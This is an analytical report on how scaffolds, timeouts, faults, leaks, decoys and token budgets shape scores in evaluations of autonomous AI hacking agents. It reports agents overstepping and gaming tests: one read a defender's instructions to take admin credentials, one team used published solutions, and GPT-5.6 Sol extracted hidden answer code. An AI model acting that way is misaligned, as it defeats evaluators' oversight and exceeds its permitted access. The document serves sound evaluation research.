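Security tools often print far more than a model can use. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), about 10% of tool outputs exceeded the model's context window, so the researchers capped each output at a few thousand characters. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which one command returned over 30,000 characters of file paths.

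The simplest way to shorten tool output is to truncate it, but if the scaffold keeps only the beginning and the tool prints its error on the last line, a failed command may look like a success. A parser extracts the fields its programmer expected, such as machine names and open services, and may drop a warning that half the machines did not respond. A second model call can summarise the output instead, but it may omit or invent details, just as a summary of the run's history may.

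Some of the text the model reads comes from the scaffold rather than from a tool. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran four models 100 times each against the same deliberately vulnerable machine. The scaffold blocked certain dangerous commands and returned a corrective message. When a model's last three replies began identically, the scaffold sent a message telling it to stop repeating itself and move on. In a defended run, a message like that would do part of the agent's replanning for it.

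If a command doesn't finish within a fixed period, the scaffold usually stops it and reports a timeout. This can happen even when nothing is wrong with the network, for example when a program stays open and waits for the user to type a reply.

EnIGMA, an early scaffold for capture-the-flag tasks, addressed this with interactive tools. According to *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), these tools let the agent open a debugging session or a server connection and send it input one line at a time. Models with access to the tools don't necessarily use them regularly. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* instead banned interactive programs, to reduce complexity and make the agent more reliable.

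### How much the tool interface can change a score

After Deng and colleagues added missing tool documentation and usage instructions to the original PentestGPT, its score on 104 short web challenges rose from 27% to 38%. Better tooling resolved 68% of failures on those challenges, but 79% of failures persisted on a company network that required longer attacks. These tests changed the agents' tools and knowledge together, so they don't isolate the effect of output handling.

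Incalmo, an attack scaffold by Singer and colleagues, changed the interface much more. The model chooses high-level tasks, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and ordinary code turns each task into commands. Separate services track what the agent has found and which routes are open. The researchers also built MHBench, the platform that supplied the 6-machine and 30-machine networks in earlier sections.

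Claude Sonnet 4 with Incalmo reached at least one critical asset in 37 of 40 undefended networks, while the same model with a plain command line and an expert-written prompt did so in 3. This measure is generous, because a network counted if the model reached one asset in any of five trials. With Incalmo, the model captured every critical asset in only 9 networks.

Singer and colleagues then removed parts of Incalmo on ten of the networks. Without the high-level tasks, none of the ten models succeeded on any network. This result probably overstates the value of the tasks, because this version limited the models to 19 predefined low-level actions. With an unrestricted command line, the best models had partly succeeded on two of the same networks. When the models kept the high-level tasks but lost access to the services, they succeeded on one to five fewer networks.

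With a plain command line, between 47% and 90% of the agents' actions were irrelevant to the attack across the models and networks the researchers analysed, which suggested poor planning. But models that had failed with a command line could direct a successful attack through Incalmo, so part of the apparent planning problem came from the interface. However, Incalmo also narrowed the choice to a few useful tasks, and Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, adds that some of Incalmo's tools were built with these particular scenarios in mind.

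Later models needed the toolkit less. For the tests in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, evaluators replaced Incalmo with a plain command line because models had improved. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 2 of 5 trials on a network modelled on the 2017 Equifax breach, but made no meaningful progress on 5 of 9 networks without the toolkit. Claude Opus 4.6 later captured 67 of 164 flags across eight undefended MHBench scenarios without Incalmo, including every flag in the four small and medium scenarios.

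The system card overstates what the five failures show when it treats them as evidence of a critical gap in the model's ability that significantly reduces the risk it poses. The evaluators left out the Incalmo toolkit, but its code is public, so an outsider could have given it to Sonnet 4.5. Earlier models using Incalmo had at least partly succeeded on nine of ten networks from the same project.

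### What a timeout can mean

A timeout can come from a defender's silent block, a failure of the test team's own connection, or a tool that is working normally but exceeds its time limit.

Suppose an evaluator knows from past runs how often each situation occurs. At a given step there is a 10% chance of a fault in the test setup, a 5% chance that the defender has blocked the route and an 85% chance of neither. A command times out with probability 0.8 during a fault, 0.9 during a block and 0.02 otherwise. These numbers are invented for illustration. The overall probability of a timeout is

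$$0.10\times0.8+0.05\times0.9+0.85\times0.02=0.142$$

and dividing each term by this total gives the probability of each explanation once a timeout has occurred.

| Explanation | Before the timeout | Chance of a timeout | After the timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in the test setup | 10% | 0.8 | 56% |
| Defender's block | 5% | 0.9 | 32% |
| Neither | 85% | 0.02 | 12% |

An assessor who counted every timeout as a defensive success would be wrong 68% of the time, even though a step is more likely to time out when it is blocked than in either of the other two cases. This error rate depends heavily on how often the defender blocks steps. If blocks affected 20% of steps instead of 5%, with faults still at 10%, the probability that a timeout came from the defender would rise from 32% to 66%.

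Checking logs helps more than refining these estimates. If a reliable infrastructure log rules out a fault, the probability of a block rises from 32% to 73%. If a reliable defender log shows no block, the probability of a fault rises to 82%. The evaluator therefore needs to match each timeout in the agent's record against both logs by time and target.

The logs may be incomplete. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), one machine ran without its monitoring software for the whole evaluation and nobody noticed. Because of another mistake, the defenders' system never matched any event to one type of attack step, connecting to other parts of the network. The range also generated events when no agents were running.

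A defender's log can also list actions that had no effect. For example, a log of the misdirected defender's commands on the two-organisation range would show blocks that never reached the target. An evaluator could detect such failures by regularly checking from a separate machine which routes work.

Some platforms make it even harder to tell why an attack failed. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) pitted attack and defence agents against each other in live competitions and could not explain a few failed break-ins. The agent might have missed a weakness, made a mistake in exploiting one, been stopped by a defence or done nothing useful. The platform did not list each machine's weaknesses, so the researchers could not check what the agent had missed.

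### Faults that lower scores

Disconnections and hung tools ended 8 of 10 Claude Opus 4.5 runs early on the 15-machine practice network, which also weakens Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' comparison of the models. As a single agent on that network, Opus 4.6 captured 14 flags and Opus 4.5 captured 8, but the 8 came from the better of only two uninterrupted runs. Opus 4.6 is probably still the stronger attacker, since it did better on the other networks too, but these scores are a poor estimate of the difference.

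Evaluators can also mistake a fault for the model's own choice. During Erdem's tests, an overloaded server at Anthropic rejected 91 of the 1,135 calls to Claude Sonnet 4. The scaffold didn't retry these calls and handled the errors like refusals, so 39 of the 100 runs ended early. An earlier draft of the paper reported a 42% refusal rate for the model. Erdem found the mistake only after auditing the full logs, which contained no case in which the model still refused after the scaffold's one follow-up prompt.

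The correction also changes the capability result. Claude fully compromised the target in 61 of 100 runs, compared with 85 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but server interruptions account for all 39 of Claude's failures. It therefore succeeded in every uninterrupted run. That 100% rate probably slightly overstates Claude's capability, because longer runs make more calls and are therefore more likely to be interrupted by an overloaded server.

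Faults on this scale are common in other agent tests. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), which tests agents on very long software projects, examined 746 failed trials. In 141 of them, the scaffold or environment crashed before the agent did anything, and the researchers couldn't confidently explain another 79. They excluded both groups, about 30% of the failed trials, from their analysis of agent failures.

If faults end the same proportion of defended and undefended runs, they lower both scores but leave the share of success the agent retains under defense roughly unchanged. But defended runs are often longer, which gives faults more time to occur. If a connection has a 5% chance of failing for good each hour, 81% of four-hour runs finish without losing it, but only 54% of twelve-hour runs do. A defender who only slowed the agent from four hours to twelve would then appear to have cut its success by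 a third.

One response is to repeat interrupted runs. *RangeFactory* (2026), which builds cyber ranges automatically, repeats runs that fail because of infrastructure and doesn't count those failures against the agent. This works well in an undefended range, but in a defended one, the defender causes some of the dropped connections. Repeating every interrupted run would then erase real defensive successes and make the agent look more resilient than it is.

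Evaluators can also look for faults before the agent starts. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks that had already been extensively reviewed, and found defects in 28. Some tasks had so little memory or disk space that even the reference solution reached the limit. After the repairs, individual agents' scores changed by up to 12 percentage points. The audit reran each task's reference solution to confirm that a correct answer still passed. Evaluators could check a cyber range in a similar way by running a scripted attack that is known to work, with the defender off, before and after each session. They would run it on a copy of the range so that it leaves nothing behind for the agent to use.

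### Leaks that raise scores

Other faults give the agent information it shouldn't have. On the same practice network, a team of Opus 4.6 agents appeared to capture 19 flags, five more than a single agent. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues later found that the team had retrieved published solutions, and could verify only 14 flags as legitimate. The team therefore had no confirmed advantage over a single agent.

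A second leak occurred in a defended run. The attack agent and the defender shared a management machine, and the attack agent found the defender's instructions there. The instructions contained the administrative credentials, which the attack agent used to bypass the defences entirely. The researchers then moved the two agents to separate machines.

Published solutions can help an agent with or without a defender, so access to them could raise or lower measured resilience. The defender's instructions exist only in the defended condition, so reading them raises only the defended score and makes the agent look better at overcoming defences.

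Only some discoveries of this kind are leaks. The monitoring system that exposed a new password was part of the simulated technology company, so a real attacker might find the same weakness. The shared management machine, by contrast, existed only because of how the researchers had arranged the test.

### Feedback that a defender falsifies

A defender can also feed the agent false information on purpose. In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a decoy system that grows as the agent explores it. A proxy in front of a real web application advertises an entrance to the decoy but leaves the application's vulnerabilities in place. When the agent looks for something that the decoy doesn't yet contain, a small language model generates it, for example a configuration file containing an account name. Ordinary code checks that the item is consistent with everything the agent has already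 seen, then stores it so that later commands return the same answer.

The researchers tested four models on 15 applications, with three runs for each combination and up to 200 tool calls per run. They counted an application as exploited if any of a model's three runs succeeded. For comparison, they tested a set of 13 fixed decoys and two existing decoy systems: Cowrie, which follows a script, and HoneyLLMd, which uses a language model to write its replies.

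| Defence | Tool calls spent on the decoy | Completion reports based on decoy evidence | Model–application pairs exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 29 of 60 |
| Fixed decoys | – | – | 29 of 60 |
| Cowrie | 15.6% | 85 of 294 | 19 of 60 |
| HoneyLLMd | 28.4% | 369 of 517 | 13 of 60 |
| AgentSnare | 49.9% | 648 of 724 | 0 of 60 |

AgentSnare took up about half of the agents' tool calls, and the agents exploited no real applications. They often dropped the fixed decoys after one or two checks, or ignored them because they didn't fit what the agent was looking for. A decoy is harder to dismiss when its replies are consistent. In a separate test with another attacking model, GPT-6 Luna wrote the decoy's replies. The attacker exploited 1 of 15 applications when the decoy had a persistent record of its contents, 4 when it didn't, and 6 when there was no defence.

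It is less clear why success fell to zero. The agents may have run out of calls or believed they had already finished. An undefended test with half the budget would help separate these explanations. False belief seems to have played a large part, since about 90% of the completion reports relied on decoy evidence. An evaluator who accepted the agents' own reports would have recorded hundreds of false successes.

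The main results come from one scaffold, a recent version of PentestGPT. Wang and colleagues also tested Rouxii, an attack agent designed to recognise decoys, but only with GPT-5.4. The decoy took up a similar share of calls in both scaffolds (39.6% with Rouxii and 37.7% with PentestGPT). The share of completion reports based on decoy evidence was lower with Rouxii (77.6%) than with PentestGPT (96.5%), so Rouxii did make the agent harder to fool. Neither scaffold exploited any application against AgentSnare, but GPT-5.4 had exploited only 3 of the 15 undefended applications in either scaffold, which left little room for a difference to appear. Claude Opus 4.6 exploited 13 of the undefended applications, so running it in both scaffolds would be a much better test.

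## Token budgets, time limits and repeated attempts

AgentSnare's decoy probably did more harm because every run had a limit of 200 tool calls. Evaluators always set some limit on tokens, turns, hours or money. When an agent is still making progress at the limit, its score partly depends on where that limit was set.

### Seven benchmarks with larger budgets

McFadyen and colleagues at AISI measured how much scores depend on the token budget. They ran six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on five non-security benchmarks with larger budgets than published evaluations usually allow. They added existing AISI results from two cyber benchmarks, a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks and a cyber range called The Last Ones. The cyber results cover ten models, including four of the original six, for a total of twelve.

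Every model in the main experiment used the same simple reason-and-act scaffold. Once the context passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced earlier turns with a summary, which let the run continue but risked losing some facts. A model could submit up to 999 answers per run. In one condition the scaffold reported whether each answer was correct, and in the other it only confirmed that the answer had been saved. The researchers ran each task five times in each condition.

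The table gives budgets in tokens and gains in percentage points. The gain is the average rise in score between the largest usual budget and the study's limit.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Largest usual budget | Limit in the study | Gain | Models still improving at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 6 of 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Some |
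| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Some |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | Some |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | None |
| Capture-the-flag tasks | 71 | – | 50 million | – | 10 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | 1 | – | 100 million | – | 3 of 5 |

Extra tokens help only if runs fail because they run out. On TerminalBench, when the scaffold told models whether their answers were correct, 39% of failed runs had used up their token budget. On SWE-Bench Pro, only about 1% of failed runs had, and nearly all the rest ended because the model kept submitting the same answer. An assessor can make the same count from the logs of any evaluation.

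### Reading a budget curve

A budget curve shows the average score at each number of tokens. If run $i$ ends with score $s_i$ and first reaches that score after $\kappa_i$ tokens, the curve for $N$ runs is

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\mathbf{1}[\kappa_i \le t]$$

where the bracket is 1 once the run has reached its score and 0 before that. One batch of long runs therefore gives the score at every smaller budget as well. This assumes that agents work the same way whatever their limit, which may not hold if the scaffold tells them how many tokens they have left.

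McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as level if it rises by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens over the last doubling of the budget, which means that doubling added less than 0.3 points. Each model made 355 attempts at the capture-the-flag tasks, so two successes between 25 and 50 million tokens would be enough for its curve to count as still rising. On The Last Ones, one extra step in one of the five runs would be enough. The "10 of 10" in the table is good evidence that the limit cut off some successes, but it doesn't show how many.

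AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on work with the evaluation company Irregular, reports that agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each equal gain took twice as many extra tokens as the last. Runs with the 50-million limit were still cheap, at about $10 on average.

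Newer models make better use of large budgets. The regression by McFadyen and colleagues on the capture-the-flag tasks covers models from o3 (April 2025) to Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). It estimates that the share of average-difficulty tasks a model could solve in at least two runs was about 49 percentage points higher for the newest model than for the oldest. It also estimates that the newest model needed about a quarter as many output tokens on the tasks it could solve. Success rose faster with extra tokens in newer models, so a low token limit tends to underestimate them by more.

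### The Last Ones

The Last Ones is the 32-step corporate network attack from AISI's earlier study of cyber ranges. The network has four subnets and about 20 machines, and the agent tries to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI gave agents up to 100 million tokens on its ranges and expected scores to keep improving beyond that, especially for recent models. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, one of these ranges, in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. But AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, both models would have had no completions, the same as the weakest model tested.

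The scores of two of the five models in the inference-compute study levelled off before 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability early in the attack, while Mythos Preview probably levelled off because it had already completed most of the steps. This suggests that more tokens wouldn't have helped either model much with the same scaffold, but a scaffold with better memory or replanning might have raised either score.

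Counting only completions would miss much of the difference between weaker models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the range once in ten attempts, while the leading American models reached step 28.5 on average. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, three runs would produce no completions 73% of the time.

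The number of steps an agent completes doesn't explain why it stopped. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that such a path can't show whether a model lacks the hacking skill for the next step or can't sustain a long plan.

These tests had no active defender. AISI also collected the cyber data separately from the main experiment, so McFadyen and colleagues left that data out of their comparisons of feedback and repeated submissions. The runs are good evidence of how far an agent can get when nobody responds, but weak evidence of how it would use a large budget after a setback. AISI has since built harder ranges, such as Zero Energy.

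### Time horizons and their token limit

AISI also summarises cyber ability as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI bases these estimates on its narrower cyber tasks, not its ranges, and has traditionally limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare them over time.

Under that limit, AISI put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 16 minutes. In November 2025 it estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

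AISI acknowledges that the limit understates what models can do. Without it, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon. The suite has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt within the limit, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it.

AISI's latest update estimates time horizons at a larger token budget, using a statistical method that accounts for runs cut off by the limit. It reports that raising the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens increased the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, which implies a doubling time about 38% shorter. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* describes a similar effect in separate work by Lyptus Research, where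 GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon at a 50% success rate rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget rose from 2 to 10 million tokens.

The 14-hour estimate is less reliable than the 2-hour one. AISI reported in its earlier post that its longest task was 12 hours long, so 14 hours is probably longer than any task it tested.

The token budget may not be the only limit on long tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens used in the most economical successful run grows roughly as the time a human needs for the task, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. By that rule, 20 times as many tokens should cover tasks at least 20 times as long, but the horizon rose only sevenfold. Agents losing earlier findings or making poor decisions could explain part of the difference, though six long tasks are too few to be confident.

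### Tokens, turns and hours

The number of actions a token budget allows varies, because the total includes input and the agent's record is counted again at every turn. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that 50 turns on SWE-Bench Pro use about 473,000 tokens and 250 turns about 16 million, which is 34 times the tokens for five times the turns. A defender who makes an agent repeat twenty steps may therefore use up far more of its budget late in a run than at the start.

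An agent can spend an hour thinking without penalty when there is no defender. McFadyen and colleagues allowed a single model call to take up to 90 minutes and reran any run that exceeded this limit. That rule is sensible for an undefended test, but the defender on the two-organisation range needed only 48 minutes to detect and block the attacker.

Defenders vary in speed too. At the technology company, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that the Opus 4.6 defender took about two hours to detect the attacker, while alias2-mini took about 20 minutes. Detecting the attacker sooner did not help alias2-mini much, because it left the main weaknesses open. An attack agent's speed could matter a great deal against a defender that was both fast and competent.

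Tokens are a poor substitute for time because agents use them at different rates. A team of agents working in parallel can use several times as many tokens per hour as a single agent. Step counts are also a poor substitute, since Bouchari and colleagues' staged scaffolds took fewer steps but more time.

### When repeated attempts stop being independent

An evaluator can spend a token budget on one long run or split it among several shorter ones. At the token limits McFadyen and colleagues used, splitting the budget among ten runs and counting a task as solved if any run succeeded raised the average score from 65.7% to 72.0% on TerminalBench and from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath. The newest models tended to gain less, and some did better with one long run. They didn't make this comparison for the cyber tasks.

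If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Five tries at 20% therefore succeed at least once with probability $1-0.8^5 \approx 0.67$.

Now suppose the first failure alerts the defender, who hardens the network and cuts the chance of each later attempt to 5%. The total becomes

$$1-0.8\times0.95^4 \approx 0.35$$

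The attacker has the same model, scaffold and number of tries, but the chance of success falls from 67% to 35%. If the defender notices only half of the failed attempts, and hardens the network after the first one it notices, the chance is about 43%. These figures are illustrative. No published test appears to have measured repeated attempts against a defender that learns between them, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' results against defended targets come from single sessions.

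The attacker may also learn between attempts. A state store that persists between them could let the agent skip its early exploration and avoid the step that gave it away, but it could also leave the agent with passwords that the defender has since changed. An evaluator who resets everything between attempts removes both kinds of learning and gets nearly independent results. These results help estimate the success rate of a first attempt, but extrapolating that rate to five attempts would probably overstate the threat to a single well-defended organisation.

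An attacker doesn't have to keep trying the same organisation. Five attempts with a 20% chance each, on five similar organisations that don't share warnings, could give a 67% chance of at least one success. Moving on can also cost less per success. A run of 100 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.6 costs about $85, according to AISI, which works out at $425 per success at a 20% success rate and $1,700 at a 5% rate. An assessor therefore needs to say whether the reported chance is for one organisation or for any of several.

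### What to plot for a defended test

The share of success an agent retains against a defender can change with the token budget even when the defender does the same thing. Suppose an agent succeeds 10% of the time with 2.5 million tokens and gains 5 percentage points with each doubling of the budget. The defender doubles the tokens needed for everything the agent does but never permanently closes a route. The agent's success rate with the defender present then equals its success rate without the defender at half the budget.

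| Token budget | Undefended | Defended | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| 10 million | 20% | 15% | 75% |
| 50 million | 32% | 27% | 84% |

An assessor who tested only at 2.5 million tokens would conclude that the defender halved the agent's success. The full curves would show that the defender only delayed the agent, and that an attacker willing to use more tokens could overcome the delay. If the defender had instead blocked the routes the agent needed, the defended curve would level off below the undefended one, and extra tokens would make little difference.

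An evaluator should therefore plot progress for both conditions twice, once against tokens used and once against hours since the attack began. The time plot should mark when the defender first detected the attack and when it first responded. Each curve should show the spread between runs, and the evaluator should report how many runs ended for each reason (a limit, a fault or the agent's decision to stop).

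$S(t)$ never falls, because it continues to count progress after the agent has lost it. This is not a problem when nobody takes machines back, but a defender may isolate a machine an hour after the agent captures it. A defended test therefore needs a second line for the access the agent currently holds, to show the loss and any recovery.

The scaffold should give the agent only the feedback that a real attacker could get. In AISI's cyber tests, the scaffold told the agent whether it had succeeded. In a range with decoys, telling the agent that a captured file was worthless would expose the decoy and raise the defended score.

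Evaluators should also report the defender's budget. On the 30-machine network, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues spent $63 on thirty separate Opus 4.6 defenders and $1.31 on a single one with control of every machine. The attacker scored zero in both cases, so the amount spent is, alone, a poor measure of how strong a defence was.

Many published evaluations don't report basic limits. Of 61 sources McFadyen and colleagues reviewed, 69% didn't give a token budget, 77% a time limit, and 56% the number of runs per task. For defended tests, evaluators should also report whether each attempt began against a fresh defender or one that had seen the earlier attempts. If the agent's results against a defender are still improving at the largest budget tested, the last result is a lower bound on what the agent could do against that defender, and any estimate for a larger budget needs a separate argument.

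## Evidence on whether the model or the scaffold sets the limit

If the model limits an attack agent's progress, a stronger model should go further in any reasonable scaffold, and a better scaffold should add little. If the scaffold sets the limit, the same model should score very differently depending on the software around it. Good evidence supports both views, but very little of it comes from tests with an active defender.

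### One scaffold with several models

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran several models in the same scaffold on the 15-machine practice network, which has 27 flags. Claude Opus 4.6 captured 14 flags, compared with 1 for alias2-mini. Claude Opus 4.5's best score was 8, but setup faults make that result hard to compare.

The attacker also ran in three configurations: a single agent, a "multi-agent" version that started helpers with separate contexts, and a "team" version that gave the helpers a shared message channel. The main agent decided how many helpers to start. With Opus 4.6, the single agent and the team each finished with 14 verified flags.

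This result suggests that the model sets the limit, though the test was narrow. Each helper has its own context window, so a team can hold more findings at once than a single agent. If forgetting had been the main obstacle on this network, the team would probably have gone further. But all three versions used the same tools, so a missing tool or an uninformative error message would have held back both the single agent and the team.

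### The Zero Energy results

AISI's Zero Energy range produced a much sharper difference between models. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Luck is an unlikely explanation, since a model with a true success rate of 75% would succeed in 12 independent runs in a row only about 3% of the time.

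AISI deliberately built a weak route into its earlier ranges but not into this one. According to AISI, the two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. A model that can build its own tools depends less on those its scaffold supplies, which also suggests that the model, rather than the scaffold, sets the limit.

The comparison isolates the model only if all three models had the same scaffold and limits. An assessor should check both in AISI's technical report before citing the result as evidence about the model. The limits could greatly affect the result. GPT-6 Astra's median solve took 42.6 hours, compared with 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, so a one-day limit would have excluded at least 6 of GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's caveat that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded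 with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

A setup error also gave the models access to internal systems from the start, although they had no login credentials. This made the range easier than AISI intended, so the successes are weaker evidence that the models could break in from outside. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same access, the error doesn't explain why it failed.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists further caveats from AISI. The range ran automated protection software, but no person or AI agent responded to the attack. AISI also expects that better scaffolding or a bigger budget could improve the results.

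These caveats affect how well the results support OpenAI's ratings. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, and AISI considers its results consistent with that. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates GPT-5.6 Sol "High". Sol's failures are weaker evidence for this lower rating than Astra's successes are for the higher one, because a success proves a capability that a failure under particular test conditions does not rule out.

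### METR's scaffolds against commercial coding agents

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, asked whether its own fairly plain scaffolds were limiting models' performance. It usually measures time horizons with either ReAct, a simple reason-and-act loop, or Triframe. In Triframe, an advisor suggests a strategy before every action, several copies of the model propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. METR compared these scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised for their own models.

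| Model | METR's scaffold | Commercial scaffold | How often the commercial scaffold came out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ReAct | Claude Code | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Triframe | Codex | 14.5% |

The last column comes from recalculating the time horizons on many random resamples of the data. A value near 50% means neither scaffold had a clear lead. The 14.5% suggests Triframe may have been slightly better than Codex, but the difference is not statistically significant.

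METR also checked whether the commercial scaffolds had too few tokens, but raising Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the preliminary result. METR also read runs where the commercial scaffolds did much worse than its own and found that some correct answers had failed because of stray spaces or line breaks, so it rescored them.

The commercial scaffolds also had weaknesses. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, although no user was present. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once completed a four-step plan, identified the solution as poor, and submitted it anyway. METR points out that people mostly use these products interactively, whereas its tests run without human input.

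These results support a narrow version of the view that the model sets the limit. Once a scaffold can run tools reliably and keep track of a long task, improving it further may add little. All four scaffolds meet that standard, so the test doesn't measure how much worse a model performs in a bad one. The tasks also involved software work with no defender who could exploit an agent's outdated information or slow change of plan.

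A scaffold can also affect what a model tries to do. In a later test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with ReAct. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR believes the prompts in a scaffold can influence how often a model cheats, so changing the scaffold could raise or lower a score without affecting the model's skill at the intended task.

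### Older attack scaffolds converge, then a new one pulls ahead

Deng and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence from attack agents. They tested older scaffolds with several generations of models, then built PentestGPT v2. The table shows the best of three trials on 104 short web challenges without a defender. The last three models used extended reasoning.

| Model | Four older scaffolds | PentestGPT v2 | Gain over the best older scaffold |
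|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27–39% | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 40–49% | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 50–61% | 85% | 24 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51–60% | 91% | 31 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45–54% | 79% | 25 points |

Deng and colleagues report that the gap between the older scaffolds halved, from 44% of the lowest score with GPT-4o to 22.5% with GPT-5. In percentage points, the gap shrank only from 12 to 9, and it was still between 9 and 11 with the three later models.

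The evidence for convergence is weaker on longer tasks. In Deng and colleagues' results table for 13 practice machines, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds grew from two machines to four. With GPT-5, four scaffolds took 7 or 8 machines, but Cochise, which specialises in company networks, took only 4. Deng and colleagues write that the gap fell from two machines to one, but the GPT-5 gap is one only if Cochise is excluded.

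Even where scores did converge, the model had not necessarily become the limit, because scaffolds that share a weakness will also score similarly. Deng and colleagues' basic GPT-5.2 agent solved 54% of the web challenges, within the 50–61% range of the older scaffolds. The older scaffolds' specialised parts therefore seem to have added little by then, which left plenty of room for a better design.

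With Opus 4.5 in both scaffolds, PentestGPT v2 scored 91% and the best older scaffold scored 60%. The paper's headline comparison gives the older scaffold 61%, but that score came from GPT-5.2. Using the same model in both widens the gap by only one percentage point.

On this test, redesigning the scaffold raised scores roughly as much as a year and a half of progress in models. The four older scaffolds gained 17 to 27 points when GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was replaced with GPT-5.2, from late 2025. PentestGPT v2 beat the best of those scaffolds by 24 to 31 points when both used the same model.

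The comparison may somewhat overstate the new scaffold's advantage. Deng and colleagues ran the older scaffolds with their default settings and original tools, and they acknowledge that tuning might have helped. Published solutions to the 13 practice machines may also have been in the models' training data. However, PentestGPT v2 with Claude Opus 4.1 completed 10 of 13 newly released machines in a live competition before any solutions were public, so memorised answers are a less likely explanation for its success. No older scaffold entered the competition for comparison.

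### When a failure persists despite better tools

Deng and colleagues read 200 failure logs, which help explain why the older scaffolds failed. Two researchers labelled each log independently and then settled their disagreements. They called a failure Type A if the agent had the right idea but lacked a tool or some knowledge, or used a tool wrongly. They called it Type B if the agent had shown earlier in the run that it could use its tools but then lost track of its findings or chose its next steps badly.

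| Failure | Type | Share of failures | Scaffold part that might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing tool or wrong syntax | A | 26% | Better tool interface |
| Misread output or missing knowledge | A | 16% | Output parser, reference library |
| Forgetting earlier findings | B | 18% | State store |
| Committing too early to one route | B | 16% | Planner |
| Poor balance between exploring and attacking | B | 12% | Planner |
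| Failing to link completed steps | B | 12% | Planner and state store |

Type A failures made up 42% of the total and Type B failures 58%. Deng and colleagues say that Type B failures persist whatever tools the agent has. An assessor could easily take this to mean that the model's limits caused more than half the failures.

But a planner and a state store are also parts of the scaffold. Deng and colleagues report that adding their method of estimating difficulty to guide the planner cut the Type B rate from 58% to 27% and left the Type A rate unchanged. The 58% was a share of all failures, but the 27% could be a share of either the original failures or those that remained. In the first case, of every 100 runs that had failed, 42 still failed for Type A reasons, 27 failed for Type B reasons and 31 now succeeded. In the second, Type B failures fell from 58 to about 16. In both cases the scaffold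 removed at least half of the failures that better tools had not fixed.

Saying that a failure "persists despite tooling" therefore rules out only one kind of repair. The planner was arguably compensating for a weakness in the model, since a better model might have planned well without help. But Deng and colleagues have released the code for PentestGPT v2, so if its planner fixes a failure, an assessor shouldn't report that failure as a lasting limit on what an outsider could do with the model.

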